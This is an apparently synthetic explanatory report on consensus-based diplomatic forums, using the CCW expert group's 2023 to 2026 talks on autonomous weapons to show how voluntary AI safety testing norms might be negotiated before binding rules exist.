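# Consensus-based forums for negotiating AI safety testing norms before binding rules exist

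## Consensus, expert groups and AI safety tests

Governments and companies test advanced AI systems to learn, among other things, whether a system could help someone break into a computer network. Each tester still largely chooses its own methods. Officials, developers and researchers are therefore trying to agree on testing norms, which are shared but not legally binding expectations about which systems to test, what to test them for, how to test them, who should do it and what should follow from the results. Many of the forums open to them decide by consensus. The chair presents a text, which is adopted if no participant formally objects, so a single participant can block it.

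Diplomats have run much of arms control by consensus for decades. The closest parallel to the AI talks is an expert group on autonomous weapons that works under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group agreed on a text in September 2026.

### What consensus means

The UN's lawyers have repeatedly noted that consensus has no authoritative definition. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2007) surveyed their opinions and drew out a working meaning, in which a body adopts a decision without a vote when no member formally objects. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea similarly defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection". Members therefore don't have to support a decision for the body to adopt it.

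A state can join a consensus even if it dislikes the text. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) describes how delegations place reservations on the record without stopping the outcome. In July 2025 the United States let a UN working group on the security of information technology adopt its final report. It then disassociated itself from four passages because they mentioned gender or the Sustainable Development Goals, but the report remained adopted.

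UN lawyers take "by consensus" in the record of a decision to mean that delegations worked together towards a generally acceptable text and that their positions are fairly close to it, while "without a vote" can indicate weaker agreement. When a UN group finished a framework on managing ammunition in 2023, Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves from it. Russia wanted the procedural report to record that there was no consensus. Other states refused, and after long negotiation they settled on "without a vote".

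Unanimity differs from consensus. In UN usage, a vote is unanimous if nobody votes against, though some may abstain. A 2018 conference on small arms adopted its outcome document by 98 votes to none, but Ebo and Prizeman point out that this was not consensus in the strict sense, because two states had objected to paragraphs on ammunition and the conference had voted on those paragraphs separately.

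Under majority voting, a minority of objectors cannot block a proposal. In the committees of the UN General Assembly, a proposal passes if more members vote for it than against it, and abstentions do not count. States considered the Arms Trade Treaty under both consensus and majority rules within weeks. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text at a conference that required consensus. Some delegations argued that overwhelming support amounted to consensus, but the president ruled that it did not. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

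A convener should find out early whether consensus is a forum's preferred method or its only one. Most UN bodies prefer consensus but can vote, and UNCITRAL notes that any single member may insist on a vote, whatever the majority thinks. In the rare bodies whose rules allow only consensus, members cannot call a vote, so one participant can "hold the others to ransom".

### Standards bodies and internet engineers

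Engineers also use the word "consensus", but in a weaker sense. Their usage matters for AI testing because they will probably settle much of the technical detail. ISO/IEC (2026), the two organisations behind most international technical standards, define consensus as broad agreement with no "sustained opposition" on substantive matters from any significant group among those affected. The chair judges whether that condition holds. An opponent has to state the objection at a minuted meeting and maintain it. The committee's leadership then assesses whether an important part of those affected supports the objection. If not, the leadership records it and carries on. Otherwise, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but it need not succeed, and ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a right of veto.

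If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds majority of the voting members may be enough to move a draft forward. The draft then goes to a ballot of national standards bodies and passes if at least two-thirds of the votes are in favour and no more than a quarter are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. Nottingham, comparing such texts, notes that EU standardisation law defines consensus in the same way.

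The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the protocols that computers use to exchange data, works by "rough consensus". In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) explains that a chair may proceed over an objection if the working group has truly considered it and has either answered it or decided that it is not a serious enough technical problem. The chair weighs the issues rather than counting supporters. If a hundred engineers back a protocol and nobody answers the five who warn that it will congest the network, there is no consensus. Once the group has answered an objection, there can still be consensus even if the objector recruits a hundred colleagues who repeat it without adding an argument. Resnick recommends that chairs ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" rather than "Is everyone OK with choice A?", because the second question draws out preferences as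 well as real obstacles.

He also condemns horse-trading, in which two sides each drop an objection to the other's proposal, because it leaves two unsolved problems in the text. Diplomats do this routinely and regard it as their job. The engineers' rule works only where participants let a chair decide whether an objection has been answered. States seldom give anyone that power over matters they regard as their own security, which is largely why they keep the stricter rule.

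### Ten positions under five rules

Suppose ten states consider a one-line norm that developers should test every new frontier model before release for its ability to help with cyberattacks. Six states support it. One has no instructions and stays neutral. Three would vote against it, though none objects strongly enough to block the text alone. One of these three has also raised a technical problem that nobody has answered: the proposed test cannot distinguish a model that is unable to carry out an attack from one that refuses to.

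| Rule | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Nobody formally objects; three states record reservations | Adopted |
| Unanimity | Three states vote against | Rejected |
| Simple majority | Six votes to three | Adopted |
| Standards bodies | The chair is in doubt, but six of nine votes is two-thirds, so the draft goes to ballot; there, one-third against exceeds the limit of a quarter | Rejected at the ballot |
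| Rough consensus | The technical problem is still open | No decision until the group deals with it |

The ballot result assumes that all three opponents give technical reasons. If two of them gave none, the count would be six to one and the draft would pass.

If one of the three opponents objects formally, the first row changes to a rejection and the other rows stay the same. The outcome under consensus therefore depends on how strongly the most opposed participant feels and what it would lose by blocking, and a head count taken beforehand is a poor guide to either.

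### How the CCW works

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text covers general matters such as who may join and how to amend it, while separate protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols. States adopted the first three with the convention in 1980: Protocol I on weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, Protocol II on mines and booby traps, and Protocol III on incendiary weapons. They added Protocol IV, on lasers designed to blind, in 1995 and amended Protocol II on 3 May 1996, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In 2003 they added Protocol V on explosive remnants of war, which are unexploded and abandoned ammunition left after fighting.

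The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has produced no new ban or limit on a type of weapon for roughly thirty years. In that time it did produce Protocol V, which legally binds parties to clear explosive remnants of war and to record where they used explosive munitions, so some press reports are wrong that it has produced no new weapons law.

In 2026, 128 states were bound by the convention as High Contracting Parties. They normally meet once a year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. The first Review Conference took place in 1995 and 1996 and, according to the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), suggested this schedule. The seventh was set for 16 to 20 November 2026.

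Consensus in the CCW rests more on habit than on treaty text. Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on disarmament diplomacy, observed that under the convention, states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", with no mention of the word consensus, and that the Review Conference's rules of procedure provide for votes in several situations. The preparatory committee for the CCW's Second Review Conference nevertheless recommended a statement affirming that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote. Other parties would therefore treat a call for a vote today as a break with that record.

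Detailed work goes to a Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name is a body of state delegations with a limited task. UN expert groups began as panels to advise the Secretary-General, but Ebo and Prizeman describe how they have become negotiating forums, partly because older disarmament bodies are deadlocked. In some cases one expert's objection has blocked a whole report. The CCW's group on autonomous weapons is open to more participants than the usual panel. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it admits all parties to the convention, as well as other states, international organisations and civil society groups. Participants that are not parties attend as observers and cannot block a decision.

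The CCW's *Final report* (2025) includes the full mandate that the parties gave the group in November 2023. The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". States that wanted a treaty could read "instrument" as a treaty, while states that did not could point to "without prejudging its nature". The group was to meet for ten days a year, finish preferably before the end of 2025, and report to the Seventh Review Conference.

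For 2026 the parties scheduled two sessions of the group, in March and from 31 August to 4 September, followed by a preparatory committee from 7 to 9 September and then the Review Conference. The conference's provisional agenda includes the group's report and, as a separate item, proposals for additional protocols. The report becomes law only if the parties turn it into a protocol and individual states then accept that protocol. A state therefore has at least three chances to block the process: when the parties write the mandate, when the group adopts its report, and when the conference decides what to do with the report.

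When a group cannot agree, the chair may still publish a summary. Digital Watch lists several, including the one that closed the 2020 session after the group failed to produce a substantive report. A chair's summary can keep ideas under discussion, but it lacks the standing of "agreed language" because delegations have not accepted its wording. Diplomats use that term for text from an earlier consensus that they can reuse without renegotiating it.

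These forums often treat silence as consent. In September 2025 three regional groups reported that they had no candidate to chair the parties' annual meeting. The Non-Aligned Movement then nominated a Ugandan ambassador, on the understanding that the meeting would be cut from three days to one and have no general debate. The parties accepted this package through a written silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. The final report lists 85 parties as taking part in the meeting. Parties that stayed away could not object to what it decided.

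### What an AI safety test is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Testers of cyber ability often use capture the flag, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The tester builds an isolated network containing a deliberately flawed server and hides a short string of characters, the flag, in a file that only an intruder could read. The model receives a written task, a command line and a limit on time or steps. It can scan the server, write and run code, read the error messages and try again. If it returns the correct string within the limit, a script marks the attempt as a success. The tester repeats the task many times because a model's output varies from run to run, then moves on to harder servers.

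Even this simple test can be run and reported in different ways. If a model captures the flag in one attempt out of five, a tester who reports success per attempt will write 20%, while a tester who reports the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts will write 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The result also depends on which tools the model has, how much effort the tester puts into drawing out its ability, and whether the developer's safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, are switched on. A failure alone therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the skill, because the model may have refused or may have needed a tool that a real attacker would supply.

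Someone still has to decide whether a model that scores 20% should be released, delayed or given stronger safeguards, and that is a judgement about acceptable risk. Other evaluations test conduct, such as whether a model given a legitimate task uses only the systems it has permission to use.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, run such tests on their own products. They have the fullest access to the model and the largest commercial interest in the result. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test models or develop testing methods, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Several of them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Independent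 evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models, sometimes before release. The access a developer gives institutes and independent evaluators heavily affects what they can find.

### Norms, standards, commitments and rules

The capture-the-flag test could enter international practice in several forms. As a voluntary norm, developers would generally be expected to test for cyber ability before release. A technical standard would specify how to build the network, how many attempts to allow, and how to report the score. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or a contract refers to it. In a political commitment, named governments or companies publicly promise to run the test, and those that break the promise damage their reputations. Failure to test has legal consequences only under a binding rule in a statute or a treaty.

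Negotiators can set out to write one kind of agreement and end up with another. Ebo and Prizeman recall that the 2001 UN conference on small arms was meant to produce a legally binding instrument but instead adopted a political framework by consensus.

UNCITRAL reports that adoption by consensus makes a decision neither more nor less binding than adoption by vote. An AI testing text that no government opposed would still be voluntary if its drafters had written it as a voluntary norm. The Arms Trade Treaty was adopted by vote, with three states against, and is binding law for the states that joined it.

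Some places have binding rules on frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and California and New York have passed laws that require large frontier developers to publish safety plans. These laws apply to companies that operate in those markets. But no international agreement requires a state or a developer to run any particular safety test on a frontier model.

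## How the CCW expert group agreed a text on autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, its software selects what to attack and when, based on sensor readings. States have discussed such weapons in CCW meetings since 2014, but the expert group did not agree on a text until September 2026. Its chair secured agreement using drafting and scheduling methods that a convener of talks on AI testing could copy. However, a few states removed a good deal of the text in the last days before agreement, and they could do the same to a text on AI testing.

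### From informal meetings to a mandate

According to Digital Watch, the parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal meetings on them from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts.

In 2018 the group, chaired by Amandeep Gill of India, agreed on ten guiding principles. *USA i Rosja blokują zakaz robotów-zabójców*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea worked to keep the principles from becoming more binding. In 2019 the group annexed its guiding principles to its report. Under one of the 2018 principles, responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. The group's draft of December 2025 repeats this principle almost word for word, as later texts often do with agreed language.

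In December 2021, supporters of a treaty failed to get the Sixth Review Conference to let the group negotiate one. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that repeatedly used the consensus rule to block such proposals. The conference instead gave the group ten days in 2022 to "elaborate, by consensus" possible measures, according to the UN (2022) record of the mandate. Almost the same phrase was used again in November 2026.

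A Pakistani diplomat later recalled that at the end of the 2023 session, at one or two in the morning, delegates were answering, passage by passage, whether they could live with the text. By the end they had deleted almost everything of substance. Resnick recommends a very similar question to chairs of engineering groups, but in Geneva a single "no" was enough to remove a passage. Just Security's *Expert backgrounder* says the group usually reaches consensus very late on the last night, dropping much-discussed provisions in the process.

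In November 2023 the parties adopted a mandate that included the words "without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, called this a "carefully crafted formula". Portugal argued in September 2026 that delegations could be flexible because they were not negotiating a treaty. Turkey, which opposed a treaty, relied on the mandate's wording to explain why it could accept the result. The formula postponed the question of legal form for three years, until the parties faced it again at the Review Conference.

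### The chair's rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. It met formally for thirty days in all, in two sessions a year. He let states present their proposals in the first session before he offered any wording. At the second session of 2024, he put forward a rolling text that combined those proposals with the group's earlier work. He described this process to the Review Conference's preparatory committee in September 2026. His account appears in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript that the UN does not treat as an official record.

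In his view, the shared text moved delegations "from political positioning to legal, military and technological consideration". A delegation that disliked a sentence had to propose a replacement, which is harder than restating a national position.

Each section of the text, which the group called a box, covered a different subject, so the chair could rewrite the description of the weapons without reopening the rules on accountability. He also rewrote quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), a list kept by a disarmament programme that follows the talks, shows a revised first box on 3 September and further suggestions for it the next day.

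The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, records the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Under this rule, a state can accept one paragraph in March and still use it as leverage over another in September, so states risk little by making early concessions. The drawback is that states can contest any paragraph until the negotiations end.

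The parties' positions remained far apart while the drafts improved. In 2025 the United States objected to the text's central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States said that the term was new, that states read such terms differently, and that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how wars may be fought, does not require it. The United States wanted the group to spell out existing rules in detail. Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. China's position affirms human control in words but leaves ample room for interpretation, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*.

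On the other side, 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. After the March 2026 session, Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, put the number at more than 70. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought the group might well fail to reach consensus on the outstanding issues and that, even if it succeeded, treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026. The group did reach consensus, but Liu's forecast about the timing of negotiations has been more accurate.

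### Preparing the final session

At the end of the March 2026 session, In den Bosch asked states how they wanted the final report to look. The transcript, in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows that their experience in 2023 strongly influenced their answers. Belgium warned against a "deleting through consensus spree" and wanted a report that preserved the group's work without making every delegation endorse every word. Pakistan and Brazil preferred to put the elements in an annex, as the group had done with the guiding principles, so that they would be kept as a unit. Russia wanted them in the conclusions, without subsections. The adopted report puts them in the conclusions, in their own subsection.

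The chair also said he would keep a future mandate out of the talks until the Review Conference. Russia agreed, adding that a report without recommendations would not be "a tragedy". But the final report did recommend that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Neither recommendation commits anyone to a treaty, so the dispute over the next mandate did not prevent agreement on the text.

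Russia asked for a draft report by early June because its ministries needed time to agree on a position, and the chair replied that other delegations had made the same request. He then kept to a tight calendar, which he set out when he opened the last session, as the UN transcript records:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Summary of the March session, issued on the chair's own responsibility |
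| 5 June | New rolling text, now without boxes |
| 19 and 22 June | Informal consultations with the parties |
| 24 June | Informal consultations with observers |
| 7 July | Draft final report, with the June text inside it |
| 11 August | "Additional suggestions" from the chair |
| 14, 18 and 25 August | Informal consultations on those suggestions |
| 31 August | Final session opens |

In den Bosch stressed that the additional suggestions in his paper of 11 August did not revise the draft report. This was useful because states could react to possible compromises without finding the official text already changed to their disadvantage, and he could drop an idea without withdrawing a draft. When the session opened, he organised the first two days around this paper instead of the report.

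### The last week

The chair told delegations on 31 August that they had the room for 30 more hours. He skipped the general exchange of views, in which each state reads out its position, because everyone already knew the positions. He limited replies to criticism to two minutes each and heard them only at the end of a morning or afternoon.

Russia accepted the rules of procedure that day on the condition that non-governmental observers did not politicise the work or accuse states. If they did, it said, its agreement would lapse and the group would have to reconsider the matter. It added that the arrangement applied only to that session and set no precedent. The chair took note and continued the meeting.

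On Thursday, 3 September, he circulated a revised draft and explained each change. He then asked for brief first reactions and told delegations not to list everything they wanted, because there were 128 parties and the report could contain only what all of them could accept. According to the UN transcript, fifteen delegations spoke before lunch and none rejected the text. Switzerland called it a possible "landing zone" and also the minimum it could accept. Belgium and Brazil warned against diluting it further. Russia saw it as a step towards consensus but wanted more "fine-tuning", particularly of wording it had not yet had time to study.

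The United States' reaction mattered most for what followed. Switzerland had named three tests for the draft: whether it was legally sound, whether it combined prohibitions with regulation, and whether it gave a strong enough basis for further work. The American delegate adopted the same tests and said that the draft did well on the second and third. He called the remaining work a "technical exercise" of stating the law correctly and marking clearly what was not law. A state with a narrow view of existing law can remove a great deal from a draft through such an exercise, however modest it sounds.

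The chair kept two parts of the text out of the Thursday afternoon reading. He was still working on paragraph 25, which describes the weapons. Many delegations had told him that paragraphs 34 to 37, on lawful use and human control, formed a package, so he took them to an informal meeting that evening. There, a delegation could give way on one paragraph and see at once what it was getting in another, instead of defending its own paragraph in public as it would have in a formal reading.

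On Friday afternoon the chair displayed the current wording and read several understandings on paragraph 25 into the record. Some states had wanted to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function. He recorded that the group had considered this and decided against it, so the description depends on what a system can do. He also explained that "specific group of targets" means targets that military personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and leave the system to choose among them, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon.

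Such understandings help when a delegation needs a clarification that would upset another delegation if it appeared in the text. They have less weight than the text because a state that later disagrees can reply that it adopted the report, not the chair's explanation of it.

Turkey then stated for the record that it could join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations. It took "must" in the draft to refer to duties that each state already had. This mattered because Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that requires states to review new weapons for legality. Turkey also read the text as not requiring constant direct human control, or the sharing of source code or training data, and repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The draft stayed unchanged, but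 the chair promised to include the statement in the record, giving Turkey a written position to cite in any later negotiation.

By then the mandate's last day was nearly over. According to the UN transcript, the chair suspended the meeting, proposed to "stop the clock" and asked the parties to return at 7.30 in the evening. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic fiction under which delegations treat a meeting as still taking place on its scheduled day, which is why sources give two dates. In den Bosch reported that the group had adopted its report on Friday, 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

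### What changed between December and September

The December 2025 text is a good baseline because it was the last version before the final year of bargaining. The adopted report numbers its paragraphs differently, so the comparison below is organized by subject. For September, the comparison relies on the chair's explanations, Turkey's statement and participants' accounts.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | September 2026 |
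|---|---|---|
| What counts as an autonomous weapon (I.1) | A system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Kept and refined, with capability as the test |
| Prohibited uses (III.1–2) | Systems that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with IHL kept |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer (III.4) | States "shall refrain" from these for systems that cannot comply with IHL | Chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
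| Human role (III.6) | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", to comply with international law, "in particular IHL" | Human role kept; reference to wider international law cut |
| Ethics (III.7) | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Cut |
| Design and development (II.4, III.8) | IHL applies to development; designers and developers must take the rules into account | References cut |
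| Legal review (IV.1) | States "should" conduct it | "Must" on the last afternoon, which Turkey read as limited to existing duties |
| Testing (IV.4) | States should ensure that people understand a system's limits and effects, by testing and realistic simulation among other means | Use and effects must be such that people can understand them |
| Bias (IV.5–6) | Measures against bias in data and against over-reliance on automation | Still in the draft on 3 September; not among the cuts that Human Rights Watch lists |
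| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Absent | Added during 2026, then cut |
| Accountability (V) | Responsibility stays with states and individuals | Kept, with changes to allow for differing national obligations |

The final wording on legal reviews was stronger than the December version, which Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, criticised for turning legal reviews, testing and training into mere recommendations. The coalition Stop Killer Robots pointed out in March that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already makes reviews compulsory. On the last afternoon, Turkey listed the paragraph on reviews among those that used "must", then said that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations. A state outside Additional Protocol I may therefore have taken on no new duty.

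It is less clear whether the clause on testing survived. The December text asked for "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". On 3 September, the chair weakened the sentence above it, which had required states to ensure that people understood a system's effects. The new wording required only that people be able to understand them, because he reasoned that nobody can guarantee understanding. His summary for the preparatory committee mentions this weaker requirement and a broad range of measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, but does not mention testing by name. Human Rights Watch does not list testing among the cuts. The clause probably survived in some form, but neither account confirms it.

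Even the December version included very little on how to test. It set no number of trials, pass mark or reporting method, and it gave outsiders no right to see results. It encouraged states to exchange practices on legal review, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Thirty days of meetings produced broad agreement on who is responsible for a weapon, but no common test that states would have to carry out.

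Human Rights Watch reports that the final text "removes references to predictability, reliability, explainability, and traceability". None of these four terms was in the earlier December text. Stop Killer Robots called for them in March 2026, and they were in the draft by 1 September, because Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered that day, urged states to keep them. Armenia still welcomed the safeguards on reliability on 3 September, but the terms were removed in the last two days. The final text was therefore weaker on these points than the summer draft, but no weaker than the December text. The cuts on design and development, ethics and wider international law went deeper, because they removed wording that was already in the December text.

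The four terms were probably dropped because delegations disagreed about them. When the chair introduced his revised draft, he said that one paragraph used terms that some delegations did not regard as agreed in IHL and did not read in the same way. He did not list the terms, but his description fits these four. He tried to save the paragraph by explaining what each concept meant in context, but that did not satisfy everyone. People who write AI tests use the same vocabulary, and a word such as "explainability" has several technical meanings, so any state that dislikes an obligation can object that its terms are undefined.

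There is little public information about who requested which cut. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, but does not specify which cuts each sought. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* cites the outlet's earlier report that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement for a human to check targets identified by AI before a strike. This is the most specific allegation, but it comes from a news outlet, not the meeting's record. The stated reasons are better documented. The United States did not want the text to present new terms as existing law, and Russia wanted to leave the form of human control to each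 state.

The chair himself deleted the paragraph on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer because he saw no usable verb. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" would have weakened duties that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text over it. The chair suggested that the subject could return in a future negotiation. When neither verb is acceptable, leaving a subject out can do less harm than adopting a weak sentence that others will later quote as agreed language.

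Small changes in how the human role is worded may also matter. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Turkey's statement three days later refers to "control and human judgment", which leaves unclear whether "human" also applies to "control". The chair said this requirement was meant to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human Rights Watch reads that wording as covering only international humanitarian law, not human rights law.

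Supporters of a treaty accepted all this because they would otherwise have lost the text. Austria said the outcome was "quite below our expectations" but still a solid basis for negotiation. Human Rights Watch said the report was "significantly watered down" but a sufficient foundation. It now counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

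The parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Russia immediately objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, join the debate, and the conference could not adopt its agenda. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that the president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, halted the proceedings before noon and was still looking for a solution six hours later. According to *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, Russia wanted to confine observers to one session at the end of the week. Campaigners suspected that Russia hoped to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine.

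In August the chair avoided a dispute over Russia's conditions on observers by taking note of them. Russia had attached the conditions to that session alone, so the argument was bound to return. In November the conference lost part of its five-day meeting to the same issue, and procedural objections later led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that the parties did not get to review how states were implementing the convention.

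The conference had two opposing proposals on substance. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. They wanted to finish within a year, RBC-Ukraine reports, citing The Guardian. Human Rights Watch had called for the same timetable in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, according to *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), a report by the American public radio station WGCU.

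Al Bayan, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them on the ground that existing international humanitarian law was enough. Accounts of France's and Germany's positions conflict. WGCU lists both among at least 50 states that sought a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, says they favoured a non-binding agreement, along with South Korea, Japan, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Published lists of supporters can therefore mislead a convener even about large, vocal states.

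The opponents also behaved differently. According to Antena 3, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the American delegation looked for wording that everyone could accept. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president because several states that were not parties had been kept out of the negotiations. The consensus rule protects those with the right to object, so it did not help the excluded states.

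The General Assembly, voting by majority, had reached very different results on the same subject. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions; Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In 2025, 156 states supported a resolution meant to back the expert group's work; Stop Killer Robots (2025) called the resolution modest. In October 2026 a resolution calling for negotiations received 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

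According to a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), carried in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the October vote took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly does. Some reports attribute the vote to the Assembly as a whole. The vote had no legal effect in Geneva, but it showed that a large majority remained in favour while opposition had grown from three states to five. The new opponents included the United States.

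The parties reached agreement early on Saturday, 21 November, after negotiating through the night. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", Thöni told reporters. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that "develop" replaced it. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes "elaborate", and Antena 3 gives a fuller phrase, "to elaborate by consensus". Peru helped to broker the compromise, according to the Swiss foreign ministry. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. States will decide the form only once they have a text of the instrument.

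Nakamitsu and Thöni both called the result a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu added that it could be seen as either a success or a disappointment, since the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and stressed that one was still possible. Thöni pointed out that after more than ten years of discussion the CCW had agreed to start drafting an international instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that campaigns for international law, spoke of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

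The earlier mandates partly support each side. In 2021 the parties told the group to elaborate possible measures, in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to elaborate the instrument itself. Each task was closer to a finished agreement than the one before, and the last at least puts the question of a binding protocol on the group's agenda. But the group must still decide by consensus, and no state has promised to accept a binding result, so Russia, the United States and Israel can let the drafting go ahead for two years and still refuse a treaty.

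## Judging whether a consensus forum is likely to agree

A government that plans years of talks about AI testing should first estimate whether the forum can agree on anything and how demanding its text could be. A forum can reach agreement without producing a demanding text. For example, the expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on much less than most participants wanted.

### The law of the least ambitious programme

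In 1980 Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist studying fisheries talks in the north-east Atlantic, proposed the law of the least ambitious programme. It holds that if an agreement needs all significant parties, and they judge it separately from other matters, they can do together only what is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*). Underdal assumed that every state a decision applies to must consent to it, that states act on the consequences they expect, and that each cares only about its own gains and losses, not about how well the others do.

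Suppose five governments are negotiating a testing norm and rate its ambition on a ten-point scale. The numbers are invented.

| Party | Highest level it accepts | What a text at that level requires |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Developers state publicly whether they tested |
| B | 4 | They also report results to their own government |
| C | 6 | An outside tester repeats the tests |
| D | 8 | Governments share the results with each other |
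| E | 9 | A bad result delays release |

Under consensus, the text cannot go above 2, because A would object. A simple majority requires three of the five votes, so C, D and E can pass a text at 6. A two-thirds rule requires four votes, which lowers the maximum to 4. In general, if a rule requires the consent of k parties, the most ambitious text that can pass is at the kth highest limit.

The majority text is three times as ambitious, but A and B can refuse to apply it. Underdal later added that only pivotal parties, those whose absence would ruin an agreement, have a real veto. Suppose A's companies train 60% of frontier models and each other party's companies train 10%. On a crude measure of ambition times coverage, a text at 2 that covers every model scores 2, while a text at 6 that covers only C, D and E scores 1.8 (6 × 0.3). If A's share is 40% and the others have 15% each, the majority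 text scores 2.7 (6 × 0.45) and is the better choice.

### Moving the most reluctant party

The other parties can compensate A for accepting more. Suppose that raising the text from 2 to 4 would leave A three units worse off and each of the four others two units better off. The others could give A a little over three of the eight units they gain, perhaps as computing time or trained testers, and still benefit, so the forum would agree on 4. Raising the text again to 6 would gain C, D and E six units in all. If A and B would need eight units in compensation, that is more than the others would gain, and the text stays at 4.

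Exemptions let duties differ between parties. If A need not report results, the text can be set at 4 for the others and 2 for A, an average of 3.6. If each party takes on duties up to its own limit, the average rises to 5.8. This works only if the others accept that some parties do less. In security matters they often don't, and a government may refuse to let outsiders test its companies' models if a rival's companies are exempt from the same test.

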